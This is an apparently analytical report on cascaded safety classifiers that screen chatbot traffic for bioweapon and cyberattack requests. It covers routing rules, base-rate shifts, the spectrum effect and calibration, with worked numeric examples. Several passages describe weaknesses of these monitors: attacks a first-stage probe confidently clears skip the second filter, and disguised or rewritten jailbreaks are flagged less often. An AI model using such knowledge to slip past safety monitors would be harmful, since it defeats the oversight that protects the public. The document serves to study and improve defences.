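# Selection effects in cascaded safety filters and their consequences for monitor calibration

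## What a cascade of safety filters is and how its errors are counted

Companies that run large chatbots screen conversations for misuse, above all for requests that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They train the chatbot to refuse such requests, but this training sometimes fails, so they also run separate classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a conversation is to be harmful. A cascade is a series of such filters in which the result of one determines whether the next one runs. In the simplest form, the first filter checks all traffic, and a second filter that needs more computation checks only what the first one sends on.

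This arrangement saves a great deal of computing, but it gives the second filter a selected sample, with a higher proportion of attacks and of harmless conversations that resemble attacks than ordinary traffic has. Error rates measured on ordinary traffic may not hold for this sample, and a score of 0.8 may correspond to a different probability of attack. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Medical researchers have long studied it in patients referred for a second test, and banks encounter it in transactions held by an automatic rule.

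The filters screen exchanges, each consisting of a user's request and the model's response. Escalating an exchange means sending it to the second filter.

### Why developers screen in stages

The strongest classifiers for this work are language models, and running one on every exchange takes a lot of computing. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first system of this kind added 23.7% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing separate classifiers for requests and responses with a single one that reads both together. The single classifier held up better against hired attackers but needed 50% more computing than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* lists heavy use of time and computing as one of two specific limitations of its reasoning classifier.

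Simple arithmetic captures what a cascade saves. If the first filter costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share e of traffic goes on, the average cost per exchange is

c₁ + e · c₂

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first filter was a language model that cost about a third as much as the second, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second. The cascade therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what the second filter would cost if it read everything. The first filter accounted for 77% of that cost, so further savings had to come from the first filter.

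The team found them in a linear probe, a small classifier that works on the chatbot's activations, the internal numbers the chatbot already computes as it writes. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. With a probe as the first stage, c₁ is close to zero and e · c₂ makes up nearly all the computation.

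Cunningham and colleagues report that if the older two-classifier system uses 100 units of compute, the single large classifier uses 150, the cascade of two language models 27.8, and the cascade with a probe 3.5. Staging accounts for only part of the reduction. A newer model and a better-engineered pipeline cut the large classifier's compute by a factor of three on their own, so the first cascade contributes roughly another factor of two. By Anthropic's estimate, the final version adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the chatbot.

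Staging also allows the first filter to raise more false alarms. If a filter refuses requests itself, nearly all of its flags must be correct, because each false alarm denies a user an answer to a legitimate question. If it only escalates requests, a false alarm uses a little extra computation and the user never notices. Developers can therefore let the first filter flag often. They also have a good reason to do so when only flagged exchanges reach the second filter, because the second filter then cannot catch an attack that the first one cleared.

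### Three designs

The Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues tried on production traffic guards the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier does not decide alone. The final score is a weighted average of the two filters' logits, a logit being a probability rewritten as the logarithm of its odds:

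z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

So the evidence that got an exchange escalated counts again in the verdict, and with slightly more than half the weight.

Anthropic ran the system through December 2025 as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions on live traffic without acting on them. Per 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 (5.5%), and the system as a whole would have refused 50 (0.05%). If the probe had refused everything it escalated, about one exchange in eighteen would have ended in a refusal, which is too many for a commercial product.

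OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a cascade of two filters with different tasks. The first, a fast topic classifier, determined only whether a text concerned biology. Any text that did went to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. This model assigned the chatbot's response to a category in a taxonomy of biological threats, and the category determined whether the user could see the response. The cascade ran on all of the product's traffic and scanned user messages, calls to outside tools and the final output.

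By June 2026, the design had expanded to cover cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). On the larger models, the first tier had become a set of topic classifiers, some working on activations, and a flag from any one triggered escalation. OpenAI also added activation classifiers that can pause a response mid-stream while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The response resumes if the content is harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company kept both parts for its September 2026 flagship, but does not give the share of traffic that the first tier escalates.

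Errors are harder to count for a topic classifier, because the topic it looks for also comes up in harmless requests. Flagging a student's question about how vaccines work is correct for a filter that looks for biology but a false alarm for one that looks for attacks. The test scores OpenAI published for its topic classifier in 2025 measure how well it recognises biology, not how well it separates attacks from harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Anthropic's probe differs by looking for the attack itself.

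Google DeepMind tested a cascade in which the first filter has the last word on easy cases. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the user's prompt alone. Their cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- at a probe score of τ₁ or less, the system clears the prompt;
- at a score of τ₂ or more, it flags the prompt;
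- in between, a language model decides.

When the cascade sent 8% of prompts to the language model, it made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. The error measure combines false alarms and misses, and weights false alarms more heavily. Another reported cascade beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, that would mean sending only about one prompt in fifty to the language model. These results come from test sets, but the research also informed the misuse probes that Google runs in public versions of Gemini.

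The routing rule decides which exchanges go on to the next filter. Anthropic and OpenAI escalate the flagged exchanges, and Google's researchers escalated the uncertain ones. A developer could also escalate some exchanges that the first filter cleared.

### Counting the errors of one filter

A filter gives each exchange a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. At or above the threshold the filter flags the exchange; below it, the filter clears the exchange. Suppose that a single filter reads 100,000 exchanges, of which 100 are attacks, with these results:

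| | Attacks | Harmless exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Cleared | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of exchanges that are attacks, here 0.1%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are attacks, here 80 of 1,079, or about 7%. About 93% of the filter's alarms are therefore false, even though it flags only 1% of harmless exchanges.

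Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. Moving the threshold to improve one therefore risks worsening the other.

Precision differs from both in that it mixes attacks and harmless exchanges, so it depends on how common attacks are:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

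If attacks made up 1% of the traffic instead of 0.1%, a filter with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would flag 800 attacks and 990 harmless exchanges. Its precision would rise from 7% to 45%.

The columns of the table also depend on a definition of an attack, which is hard to settle in biology. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a deliberate safety margin of content that the classifier blocks even though it is very likely harmless. Anthropic counts a block inside this margin as a false positive, but an evaluator who scored the classifier against everything it was built to block would count it as a success.

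### Why a refusal rate is not a false-positive rate

A company can read its refusal rate straight from its logs. To learn its false-positive rate it must also know which exchanges were harmless, and for that somebody has to check them. The two are related by

refusal rate = sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

where the first term is the attacks that the system stops. In the table above the difference is slight, 1.08% against 1%, because false alarms swamp the catches. In a system that refuses very little, the caught attacks can be a large part of the total.

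People have misread Anthropic's 0.05% figure, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the proportion of all queries refused. Anthropic's own summary of the work describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", and United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports it as a "false positive rate". A 0.05% refusal rate means 50 refusals in 100,000 queries. If all 50 were mistakes, the false-positive rate was 0.05%. If 30 of them were attacks, it was 0.02%, and if all were attacks, it was zero. As long as attacks are rare, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.05%, so the misreading doesn't make the system look better than it is. But precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the figure gives no information about attacks that the system missed.

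Refusal rates are even less reliable for comparing systems. Cunningham and colleagues give production refusal rates of 0.036% for their cascade of two language models and 0.050% for the later one with a probe. The increase could come from more false alarms, more attacks caught, or a change in what users were asking. The size of a reported improvement also depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, measured from the 0.38% that it published for its original system in 2025. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that the older type of system refused in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison.

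Flag rates also depend on what a company counts. At the launch of Fable 5, which passes most flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. A session of fifty exchanges counts as affected even if only one triggers a fallback, so the share of exchanges affected could be far smaller than 5%. That August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It had aimed the change at harmless requests, and most of the flags removed were probably false positives, but the percentage does not separate them from correct flags.

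### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Engineers who build these filters often use "calibrate" to mean choosing a classifier's threshold to reach a certain flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, calibrated several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The flag rate at a given threshold depends on the traffic as well as the classifier. Their single large classifier, set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.038% of production traffic.

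Statisticians instead call a score calibrated if it equals the observed frequency of what it predicts. For example, 80% of exchanges with a calibrated score of 0.8 are attacks. In symbols, P(attack | score = s) = s for every value s that the filter gives.

A filter can have either property without the other. If a filter has calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.9, squaring every score and moving the threshold to 0.81 leaves it flagging exactly the same exchanges, so its flag rate stays on target. But the exchanges that used to score 0.8 now score 0.64, although 80% of them are still attacks. A filter that gave each of the 100,000 exchanges in the table a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated, since 0.1% of them are attacks, but useless. It is clearer to describe setting a threshold as just that, and to keep "calibrated" for scores that match frequencies.

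The scale of the scores matters more in a cascade like Anthropic's, which averages the logits of two filters. Squaring only one filter's scores would change the average and could change which exchanges the system refuses.

A flag rate and a calibrated score apply to the traffic they were established on, and the second filter in a cascade receives different traffic. The 50 refusals in Anthropic's shadow deployment are 0.05% of all 100,000 exchanges but 0.9% of the 5,500 that the probe escalated. Those two rates differ only in their denominator. But the 5,500 were not a random sample, and they differ in kind from the 94,500 that the probe cleared. Which of the base rate, sensitivity, false-positive rate, precision and meaning of a score change when a filter receives only what another filter escalated?

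## Which cases reach the second filter

Which cases reach the second filter depends on the routing rule. Under the rule that Anthropic and OpenAI use, most attacks that reach it are ones the first filter recognised easily. Descriptions of cascades often suggest instead that later filters get the hard cases, because earlier ones have already dealt with the easy ones, but this is usually true only of harmless exchanges.

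The idea goes back at least to *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004). Viola and Jones built a cascade of 38 classifiers that searches photographs for faces patch by patch, and they wrote that the examples that get through the first stage are "harder" than typical ones. This was true of the patches without a face. The first classifier rejected about half of those but kept close to 100% of the faces, so the second classifier received nearly the same mix of easy and hard faces as the first. In a smaller experiment with ten stages, they trained the first stage on random non-face patches and the second on the first stage's false positives, using the same 5,000 faces for both. By the last stages, the cascade might have to go through hundreds of millions of non-faces to find 10,000 that the earlier stages got wrong.

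Papers on safety filters use similar language. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which pairs a small text classifier with an 8-billion-parameter language model, recommends escalating "only uncertain or structurally difficult cases". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that the compute their cascade uses to classify an exchange "depends on input complexity". This describes their rule loosely, because the rule escalates exchanges that the first filter scores highly. A crude request for weapon instructions therefore reaches the second filter, but an attack disguised well enough to score low does not.

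### Three routing rules

An earlier study for Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), used the company's rule in its simplest form. The second filter alone judges the prompts that the first filter flags, and prompts that the first filter clears get no further check. Laboratories confirm infections with HIV and hepatitis B and C in the same way, running the second test only on people who tested positive on the first (*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*). *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this rule by its medical name, "believe the negative", meaning that a negative result on either test is final.

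The opposite rule is to block whatever the first filter flags and send whatever it clears to the second. Amazon's chatbot filters follow this rule. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a flagged request gets a standard refusal and the service discards the model's output. If the request passes, the service checks the response. The system in Anthropic's original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025) also had one classifier that could block requests and another that checked responses. Under this rule the second filter gets the attacks that the first one missed, so the common statement holds. Doctors call it "believe the positive", since one positive result is enough for a diagnosis and only people with a negative first result need another test. In both systems the two filters also read different text, so selection accounts for only part of any difference in their error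 rates.

Google's researchers escalated the exchanges that fell between two thresholds, a rule known in medicine as "believe the extreme". *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule repeatedly within one classifier, which starts as a linear probe and adds more complex terms one at a time. It stops as soon as the estimated probability of harm is at most τ or at least 1 − τ. The developer decides how much traffic counts as uncertain. On the benchmark PolyGuard, raising the threshold in the *GLiNER Guard* cascade from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the share of prompts sent to the larger model from 43% to 62%.

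Alzheimer's researchers have adopted the same rule for a blood test that measures the protein p-tau217. In *A two-step workflow based on plasma p-tau217*, Brum, Cullen and colleagues (2023) proposed further testing, by brain scan or spinal fluid analysis, "only in uncertain cases". *Cut‐points and gray zones* explains that a single cut-off has to compromise between missed cases and false alarms, whereas with two cut-offs doctors can set the lower one to avoid missed cases and the upper one to avoid false alarms. In a study of Chinese patients, *Validation of the robustness of blood-based biomarkers for predicting amyloid-β positivity*, no single cut-off gave both a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% or less. With two cut-offs, 51% of patients fell below the lower one, 33% fell above the upper one, and the 16% in between needed the second test.

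The table lists what each rule keeps away from the second filter.

| Routing rule | Medical name | Removed from the attacks | Removed from harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate the flagged | Believe the negative | Attacks that the first filter misses, mostly disguised ones | Most ordinary exchanges and some look-alikes |
| Block the flagged, pass on the cleared | Believe the positive | Attacks that the first filter catches, mostly plain ones | The few exchanges that it mistakes for attacks, often look-alikes |
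| Escalate the uncertain | Believe the extreme | Attacks with very high scores and attacks with very low scores | Most ordinary exchanges, and the few harmless ones with very high scores |

Under "believe the extreme", the first filter's score determines which cases count as extreme, so an attack that the first filter confidently classifies as harmless never reaches the second filter. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may exploit this weakness in cascades generally. Only the blocking rule avoids this weakness, because the second filter checks everything that the first filter clears.

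### The base rate after escalation

Routing changes how common attacks are, and a short formula gives the size of the change. Let p be the base rate, s the first filter's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. If the flagged exchanges go on, the share of all traffic that reaches the second filter is the same sum that gives a single filter's refusal rate:

p · s + (1 − p) · f

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* uses this sum to work out how often doctors will need a second test. Dividing the attacks in the first term by the harmless exchanges in the second gives the odds of attack among escalated exchanges:

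odds after escalation = p / (1 − p) × s / f = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

The factor s / f is known in medical statistics as the positive likelihood ratio. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed data from 1,309 people in Oxford with bowel symptoms, 10 of whom had colorectal cancer. A first stool test was positive for 9 of those 10 and for 129 of the 1,299 others, so its sensitivity was 90%, its false-positive rate was 9.9%, and the ratio was about 9. The odds of cancer were therefore about nine times higher among people who tested positive (9 to 129) than in the whole group (10 to 1,299). The share of people with cancer was 6.5% among those who tested positive, compared with 0.8% in the whole group.

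When the second filter receives the cleared exchanges instead, the factor becomes (1 − s) / (1 − f). A blocking filter's false-positive rate is tiny, so the denominator is close to 1 and the odds are multiplied by roughly the share of attacks that the first filter misses. When the second filter receives the uncertain exchanges, the factor is the share of attacks that score between the two thresholds divided by the share of harmless exchanges that do.

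A developer who doesn't know the false-positive rate can still limit how much escalation could raise the base rate. If the first filter escalates a share e of traffic, the new base rate is p · s / e. Since s cannot exceed 1, escalation can multiply the base rate by at most 1 / e. The probe in Anthropic's shadow deployment escalated 5.5% of traffic, so attacks were at most about 18 times as common in the traffic reaching the second filter as in all traffic.

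### One million exchanges

Suppose a chatbot with cascaded filters handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are attacks. In 700 of these, the plain attacks, the user openly asks for something harmful, and in the other 300, the disguised attacks, the user hides the purpose. Of the 999,000 harmless exchanges, 979,000 are ordinary and 20,000 are look-alikes of attacks, known in machine learning as hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues give a typical one from cybersecurity, a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exploited a known software flaw.

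The first filter flags 99% of the plain attacks, 60% of the disguised attacks, 2% of the ordinary exchanges and 60% of the look-alikes. If the flagged exchanges go on, the second filter receives:

- 693 plain and 180 disguised attacks, 873 in all;
- 19,580 ordinary exchanges and 12,000 look-alikes, 31,580 in all.

The first filter has a sensitivity of 87.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.16%, so it is 27.6 times as likely to flag an attack as a benign case. This raises the odds of attack from 1:999 in the original traffic to 27.6:999 among the cases that reach the second filter, and the base rate from 0.1% to 2.7%.

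The formula gives the correct base rate, but it doesn't show which attacks and which harmless exchanges were escalated. A different first filter could have the same overall rates but not distinguish between the kinds of exchange within each class, flagging 87.3% of both kinds of attack and 3.16% of both kinds of harmless exchange. It would also escalate 873 attacks and 31,580 harmless exchanges, so the base rate would still be 2.7%. But only about 630 of those harmless exchanges would be look-alikes, compared with 12,000 under the original filter.

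A similar calculation gives the mix within a class. The share of a group after escalation is its share before, multiplied by the group's own flag rate and divided by the flag rate of its class:

- look-alikes among harmless exchanges: 2.0% × 60 / 3.16 = 38%;
- disguised attacks among attacks: 30% × 60 / 87.3 = 21%.

The harmless exchanges that reach the second filter are harder to tell from attacks than harmless exchanges in general, just as Viola and Jones found that the non-faces passed on by their first filter were harder to tell from faces. The attacks that reach it are easier to detect on average, because the first filter missed 120 of the 300 disguised attacks but only 7 of the 700 plain ones. A lower first threshold shifts the mix of attacks less. Viola and Jones set theirs low enough to keep nearly every face, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first threshold in their cascade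 of two language models so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests. A first filter that flags nearly every attack leaves the mix almost unchanged, at least for the kinds of attack the developer used to set the threshold.

The example's flag rates are invented, but real filters show the same pattern. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of look-alikes. It caught 91% of plain attacks and 58% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise them. Applied to the million exchanges above, these rates would raise the base rate to 9% among the exchanges that reach the second filter, and look-alikes would make up 16% of the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model in the same comparison, also flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but flagged 25.5% of look-alikes,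 which would raise that 16% to 43%. The 38% in the example is therefore plausible but depends heavily on the filter. Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's threshold for use on its own. A lower threshold, suited to a filter that only escalates, would flag more of every group.

### The same traffic under the other rules

A filter that blocks exchanges has to be much more selective about what it flags. Suppose the first filter now flags 90% of the plain attacks, 20% of the disguised ones, 0.01% of the ordinary exchanges and 1% of the look-alikes. It blocks 690 attacks and only 298 of the 999,000 harmless exchanges, so the harmless traffic reaching the second filter is practically the same as before. The second filter also receives 70 plain and 240 disguised attacks. The base rate of attacks falls from 0.1% to 0.031%, and disguised attacks now make up 77% of the attacks that arrive.

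This rule saves almost no computing on the second filter, which still processes 99.9% of the traffic. It makes sense when the second filter takes little computing to run or checks something the first could not. For example, Amazon's service checks the response after the request has passed.

To show what happens when the uncertain exchanges go to the second filter, we treat the two sets of flag rates as coming from one filter with a low and a high threshold, as in Google's cascade. The table compares what reaches the second filter under the three rules.

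| | All traffic | Flagged go on | Cleared go on | Uncertain go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attacks | 700 | 693 | 70 | 63 |
| Disguised attacks | 300 | 180 | 240 | 120 |
| Ordinary exchanges | 979,000 | 19,580 | 978,902 | 19,482 |
| Look-alikes | 20,000 | 12,000 | 19,800 | 11,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 32,453 | 999,012 | 31,465 |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.031% | 0.58% |
| Disguised, as a share of attacks | 30% | 21% | 77% | 66% |
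| Look-alikes, as a share of harmless exchanges | 2% | 38% | 2% | 38% |

Escalating only uncertain exchanges instead of all flagged ones reduces the second filter's workload by 988 exchanges, or about 3%. But 690 of the 988 are attacks, nearly all of them plain. Removing them lowers the base rate of attacks by almost four-fifths and raises the share of attacks that are disguised from a fifth to two-thirds. A developer who added an upper threshold to an existing cascade would hardly notice a change in the volume of escalated traffic, despite the large change in the kinds of attacks the second filter receives.

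The rarity of attacks also weakens a medical argument for "believe the extreme". Ahmed, McClish and Schubert (2011), in *Accuracy and cost comparison in medical testing using sequential testing strategies*, compared the three rules, assuming that the two tests' results follow a joint normal distribution. The share of people who needed both tests, their measure of cost, was always lowest under "believe the extreme". Its best trade-off between sensitivity and false positives was also never worse than that of the other two rules. The trade-off result follows from the definitions, because the rule becomes "believe the negative" if nobody reaches its upper cut-off and "believe the positive" if everybody exceeds its lower cut-off.

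Escalating only the uncertain cases requires fewer second tests than "believe the negative" because the first test settles some cases as positive. In the Alzheimer's study, it settled 33% of patients this way, which cut the share who needed a second test from 49% to 16%. In the example, the first filter settles only 0.1% of exchanges this way, so the upper threshold would save very little computing. It would let the system stop obvious attacks without waiting for the second filter, but it would also block 298 harmless exchanges without a second check.

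Whichever rule a developer picks, which cases count as easy or hard depends on the first filter. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wrapping a request so that a model complies) and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten. Another probe, an early design from Google's automated search tool AlphaEvolve, missed 42% of the known jailbreaks and 28% of the rewritten attacks. In a cascade that escalates flagged cases, replacing the first probe with the second would send far fewer known jailbreaks and more rewritten attacks to the second filter, even if the traffic and the routing rule stayed the same.

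## Why the second filter's error rates change

The second filter's sensitivity and false-positive rate depend on the mix of easy and hard cases, which changes in most cascades. The rule that students of statistics often learn, that only precision depends on the population, fails when that mix changes. A developer therefore usually can't measure the second filter once on ordinary traffic and adjust only for the higher base rate among escalated exchanges.

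The belief that a test's error rates don't depend on the population goes back to early work on the mathematics of diagnosis. Medical papers usually report specificity, the share of healthy people that a test clears, which is one minus the false-positive rate. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted thought that sensitivity and specificity depended on the biology of the disease but not on the population. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) called the two measures "fixed" for any test with a yes-or-no result, though they were contrasting such tests with ones whose cut-off a doctor can move. *An ontological analysis* gives two reasons why the belief is false. Most yes-or-no tests divide a continuous scale in two, and a disease can be more severe in one population than in another.

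### The spectrum effect

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if it covers too narrow a range of sick or healthy people. The spectrum effect is a change in a test's sensitivity or false-positive rate caused by a different mix of easy and hard cases.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, use traits that vary continuously, such as blood sugar, to explain why a test's error rates change with the group being tested. In their model, a person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L, but the doctor sees only a measurement that contains some error. The error rarely matters for someone whose true value is 4 or 12, but it can easily put someone at 6.9 or 7.1 on the wrong side of the threshold. The test's error rates therefore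 depend on how many people are close to the threshold. In two simulations where 20% of people had the disease, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5% when many people were near the threshold, compared with 98% and 1% when few were.

These simulations kept the base rate the same, so they separate the spectrum effect from a change of base rate, though in practice the two usually occur together. Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe a hypothetical family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection. Of his patients with respiratory symptoms, 10% have such an infection. One study compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Another tested a cross-section of the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive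 rate of 8%. The doctor would estimate that a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection if he relied on the hospital study, but a 50% chance if he relied on the population study. Testing a filter only on blunt requests for weapon instructions and on everyday chat has the same flaw as the hospital study.

In the example of one million exchanges, the first filter flags 87.3% of attacks and 3.16% of harmless exchanges. It flags look-alikes 30 times as often as ordinary exchanges. If it flagged every kind of attack at the same rate, and every kind of harmless exchange at the same rate, escalation would change the second filter's precision but not its sensitivity or false-positive rate.

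Suppose the second filter flags 98% of plain attacks, 70% of disguised attacks, 0.05% of ordinary exchanges and 5% of look-alikes, regardless of what the first filter decided. If it read all the traffic, it would flag:

- 686 plain and 210 disguised attacks, or 896 of 1,000, a sensitivity of 89.6%;
- about 490 ordinary exchanges and 1,000 look-alikes, or 1,490 of 999,000, a false-positive rate of 0.149%.

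Among the exchanges that the first filter escalates, it flags:

- 679 plain and 126 disguised attacks, or 805 of 873, a sensitivity of 92.2%;
- about 10 ordinary exchanges and 600 look-alikes, or 610 of 31,580, a false-positive rate of 1.93%.

The false-positive rate rises thirteenfold, although the second filter treats each kind of exchange exactly as before. A filter's rate for a whole class is the average of its rates for the groups in that class, weighted by their shares. After escalation, look-alikes make up 38% of the harmless exchanges instead of 2%, so the weighted average is

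0.62 × 0.05% + 0.38 × 5% = 1.93%

The same calculation gives the second filter's error rates under the other routing rules:

| | All traffic | Flagged go on | Cleared go on | Uncertain go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.6% | 92.2% | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| False-positive rate | 0.149% | 1.93% | 0.148% | 1.92% |

When the first filter passes on what it clears, the second filter's sensitivity drops to 76.3%, because most of the attacks it receives are disguised. Its false-positive rate hardly changes, because the first filter blocks so few harmless exchanges. When the first filter instead passes on the exchanges it is uncertain about, both rates are worse than on all traffic. Only the second filter's input has changed in these cases, but an engineer who compared any of these figures with the standalone rates might conclude that the filter itself had improved or broken down.

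In Google's tests, a real filter's error rates differed widely between kinds of prompt. Kramár and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash one fixed set of instructions for spotting cyberattack requests. The model wrongly flagged 0.3% of short, ordinary coding prompts, 14.09% of short harmless prompts that resembled attacks, and 19.67% of such look-alikes that ran over several turns of conversation. It caught 91% of short attacks but 79% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

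We can apply these rates to the example's million exchanges, with Google's selected probe as the first filter and Flash as the second. If the two filters err independently within each kind of exchange, Flash's false-positive rate rises from 0.58% on all traffic to 2.6% on the exchanges the probe flags. Its sensitivity barely changes, from 88% to 89%. The false-positive rate rises less than in the invented example, mainly because Flash flags ordinary prompts more often and the probe passes on a smaller share of look-alikes.

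A change of population does not always have a visible effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, in about a third of which sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with how common the disease was. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that the base rate rose. They also report that when doctors select patients with symptoms or risk factors for a test designed for everyone, sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The second filter's sensitivity and specificity change in the same directions when it receives flagged exchanges.

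### Bias or real difference

Medical researchers disagree about whether to call this a bias. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "effect", because the variation between groups of patients is real and no study design could remove it. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, keeps the older term, "bias", and writes from a family doctor's point of view. Studies tend to publish weighted averages over broad populations, and these averages may be inaccurate for the kind of patient the doctor is treating.

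*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) defines a spectrum effect as a difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups. It calls this a spectrum bias when the difference also changes the likelihood ratio, and with it the probability of disease after a given result. For example, if a test's sensitivity and false-positive rate were both higher in one group by the same factor, a positive result would be equally strong evidence in every group, so there would be a spectrum effect but no spectrum bias.

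The example has both. On all traffic, the second filter is 601 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless exchange (89.6% against 0.149%). On escalated traffic, it is only 48 times as likely (92.2% against 1.93%). A developer who applied the standalone ratio to the escalated exchanges would expect attacks to make up 94% of the exchanges that both filters flag, but the true figure is 57%. For the same reason, a given score from the second filter can mean something different on escalated traffic than on all traffic.

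The disagreement is largely about whether to use the word "effect" or "bias". The rates of 1.93% for escalated traffic and 0.149% for all traffic are both correct, and the error comes from using one in place of the other. "Effect" is therefore the better word for the filter's behaviour, and "bias" for a wrong estimate of it.

### Conditional dependence

The same change can also be described by comparing the two filters' decisions on each exchange. Two filters are conditionally independent if, among attacks, the first filter's decision gives no information about the second's, and the same holds among harmless exchanges. Conditional dependence is the tendency of two filters to err on the same cases when attacks and harmless exchanges are considered separately. This separation matters because any two useful filters both flag attacks, so they agree more often than chance over all traffic.

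Let f₁ and f₂ be the filters' standalone false-positive rates, and g₂ the second filter's conditional rate on the exchanges that the first one flags. When the system refuses only what both filters flag, the false-positive rate of the whole pipeline is

f₁ × g₂ = f₁ × f₂ + covariance

The covariance is calculated over harmless exchanges, with each flag counted as 1 and each clearance as 0. It is zero if the filters are conditionally independent, positive if they tend to flag the same harmless exchanges, and negative if they tend to flag different ones. The formula for sensitivity has the same form, with the covariance calculated over attacks.

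Multiplying standalone error rates is a common shortcut for estimating how often two filters both err. The main model in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* assumes that a rapid COVID-19 test wrongly flags 3% of uninfected people and a laboratory test 2%. It therefore predicts that 0.06% of uninfected people, or 48 of 80,000, will be wrongly flagged by both. This holds only if the tests err independently, an assumption the paper relaxes in a supplement.

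In the example, the shortcut underestimates false alarms by a factor of 13. It gives a pipeline false-positive rate of 3.16% × 0.149% = 0.0047%, or 47 false alarms. The true rate is 3.16% × 1.93% = 0.061%, or 610 false alarms. The second filter would wrongly flag 1,490 exchanges if it read everything. The first filter clears only 59% of these, rather than the 97% used in the shortcut, because two-thirds of them are look-alikes, and the first filter flags most look-alikes.

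The correlation behind this thirteenfold error is small. Statisticians measure the correlation between two yes-or-no results with the phi coefficient, φ, which is zero for independent results and 1 for identical ones. Rewriting the covariance in terms of φ gives

true pipeline rate / predicted rate = 1 + φ × √[(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) / (f₁ × f₂)]

Among the harmless exchanges, φ is only 0.083, but the square root is about 143 because both filters flag so few of them, so the ratio is 13. Among the attacks, φ is 0.23, nearly three times as large, yet it raises the pipeline's sensitivity only from the predicted 78.2% to 80.5%. A correlation of 0.083, which engineers might reasonably ignore in other settings, can account for nearly all the false alarms in a cascade where they are rare.

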